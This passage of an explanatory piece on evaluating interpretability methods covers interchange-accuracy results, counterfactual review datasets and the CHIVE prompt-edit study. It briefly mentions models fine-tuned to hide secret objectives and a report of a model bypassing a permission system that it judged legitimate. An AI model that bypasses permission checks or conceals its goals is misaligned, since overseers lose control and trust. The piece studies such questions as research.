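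Another task tests whether a patch changes one fact about a city and leaves the others alone. If an experimenter patches Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should answer "Japan" when asked for Paris's country, but still answer "Europe" when asked for its continent. Half the prompts are about the patched attribute and half are about another one, so a patch that does nothing scores about 50%.

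The table shows interchange accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. One column is for distributed alignment search, which trains directions to fit the algorithm, and the other is for replacing the whole vector.

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the right option | 94 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 46 (68) |
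| City's continent | 75 (83) | 53 (62) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 47 (57) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 35 (45) |

The trained directions separated position from label well. They did much worse on a city's country, a kind of fact people often cite in counterfactuals about language models. Even at the best layer, the answer was wrong for more than a third of the pairs, so a researcher who relied on this label for an individual prompt would often be wrong.

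Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of success in locating the carry in Llama, and did no better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. The models may add without using a carry, or they may store the carry in a form that linear directions cannot capture. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the hypothesis has the wrong algorithm or the wrong site.

Features from sparse autoencoders did no better overall than the untransformed numbers in the activation. Distributed alignment search usually did best, but Makelov and colleagues' experiments showed that a trained direction can work even where the model does not store the property.

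Researchers often test interpretability tools on models fine-tuned to hide a secret word or objective. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that the secret tends to show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so a tool can find it by looking for something out of place. When a model behaves oddly without such training, the cause is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, and a tool that finds planted secrets may not find it.

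*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests the measures researchers use to judge explanations. Its method edits the knowledge stored in a model, then produces pairs of explanations, one faithful to the edited model and one not. A good measure should score the faithful one higher. Measures with continuous scores were more informative than yes-or-no ones, though they could be too sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

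### Texts that differ in one concept

Known answers can also come from pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. CEBaB, a 2022 dataset, contains restaurant reviews and versions that people rewrote to change what the review says about the food, service, ambiance or noise. A researcher has a model predict the star rating of each version. If the prediction drops from four stars to two when the food goes from good to bad, the effect of that change on the predicted rating is −2 stars. The researcher can then check a method's estimate of the effect against this measured value.

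Geiger and colleagues fit CEBaB into causal abstraction by treating the diner's experience as part of the causal model. The quality of the food affects the text, the text affects the activations, and the activations affect the rating. Leaving out everything between the food and the rating gives a two-variable model, which describes the effect of a concept in the world but doesn't show where the network represents it.

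Because rewriting texts by hand is slow, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, propose having a language model generate the counterfactual text. This makes it practical to study many more texts, but the generated version may also differ from the original in unintended ways. For example, when the model adds a complaint about the food, it might also make the whole review sound angrier.

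A researcher who patches an activation knows exactly which numbers changed but not what the change means. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues convert an edited activation into an edited text in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*. If a researcher alters an activation to change a person's gender and the resulting text also gives the person a different job, the edit has changed more than gender.

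### CHIVE: testing explanations on behaviour found in the wild

All these tests start with a concept that someone chose in advance. CHIVE, which Karvonen and colleagues developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and finds out by experiment which changes to the prompt would remove it. The name stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. For the evaluation data, the process was as follows:

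1. Sample. Run the model under study 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. The question then stays fixed.
3. Investigate. An agent running on the same model tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, including some meant to refute rival explanations. Each edit gets 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for each response.
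4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations with high scores remain.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including `max` and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

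Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item describes an edit and claims that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop everything in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected those edits to try.

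They also removed claims with vague mechanisms, results that did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, these filters and balancing the true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The filters exclude cases where trivial rewording changes the output for no apparent reason, such as a story's hero becoming Anna instead of Sarah, so a good explanation ought to predict the remaining claims.

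### Reading activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help to predict these outcomes. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times to read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
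- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, each with a short description.

The table gives AUROC, here the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
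|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Results were similar when the model under study was Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or the number of positions per call shifted Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no shift was distinguishable from zero. An automated overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either.

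The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned that name, and Gemma had copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name because it was famous, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the predictor had picked up that "xqc" appeared only in that setting, and had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

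The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Hints of a causal link were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

Some researchers say that such tools are better for suggesting hypotheses than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. The reported cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts for every behaviour. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that the tool found causes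 a reader would not have thought of.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so they showed no sign of drawing on private knowledge of their internal states. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

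### What CHIVE implies for claims about activations

CHIVE did not test activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could patch would come close to running the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. The findings are evidence against inferring a cause from what an activation seems to represent, but they don't show how well patched runs would have done. They also don't cover attribution graphs, which use the model's weights as well as its activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, in which case tools that use the weights could do better.

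The distinction matters for safety reports. In a blog post about the paper, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent Anthropic report's statement that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. The statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

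CHIVE still describes the tools as useful for detecting internal states that no other method can reveal. The behaviours it studied were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Concealment or awareness of being tested might have clearer representations, but CHIVE provides no evidence of this. Since the tools didn't help with simple causes, there is not yet good reason to trust them on harder ones.

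The experiments support strong claims about how the wording of an individual prompt affects the output, but not about the effect of any activation. Renaming the parameters cut Gemma's error rate from 87% to 3%. If those rates are accurate, the bounds for sampled outputs imply that at least 96% of the responses with the mistake would not have had it under the new names, whatever rule connects the random draws. But the new names can change every activation from that point in the prompt onwards, and the experiment cannot show which of those changes mattered.

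An experimenter could then run a patch with the edited prompt as the source, since it differs from the original in one respect and the edit has a known effect. The experimenter would keep the names `max` and `min` in the original prompt and insert the activations that the model computed over `a` and `b`, one layer at a time. If the mistake disappeared, those activations would be enough to prevent it on this prompt. To show that they work by removing the suggestion of a range, the experimenter could repeat the patch with activations from other neutral names, which should also prevent the mistake, and from `upper` and `lower`, which should not. These predictions follow from what CHIVE's agent had already found when it put both kinds of names in the prompt itself.
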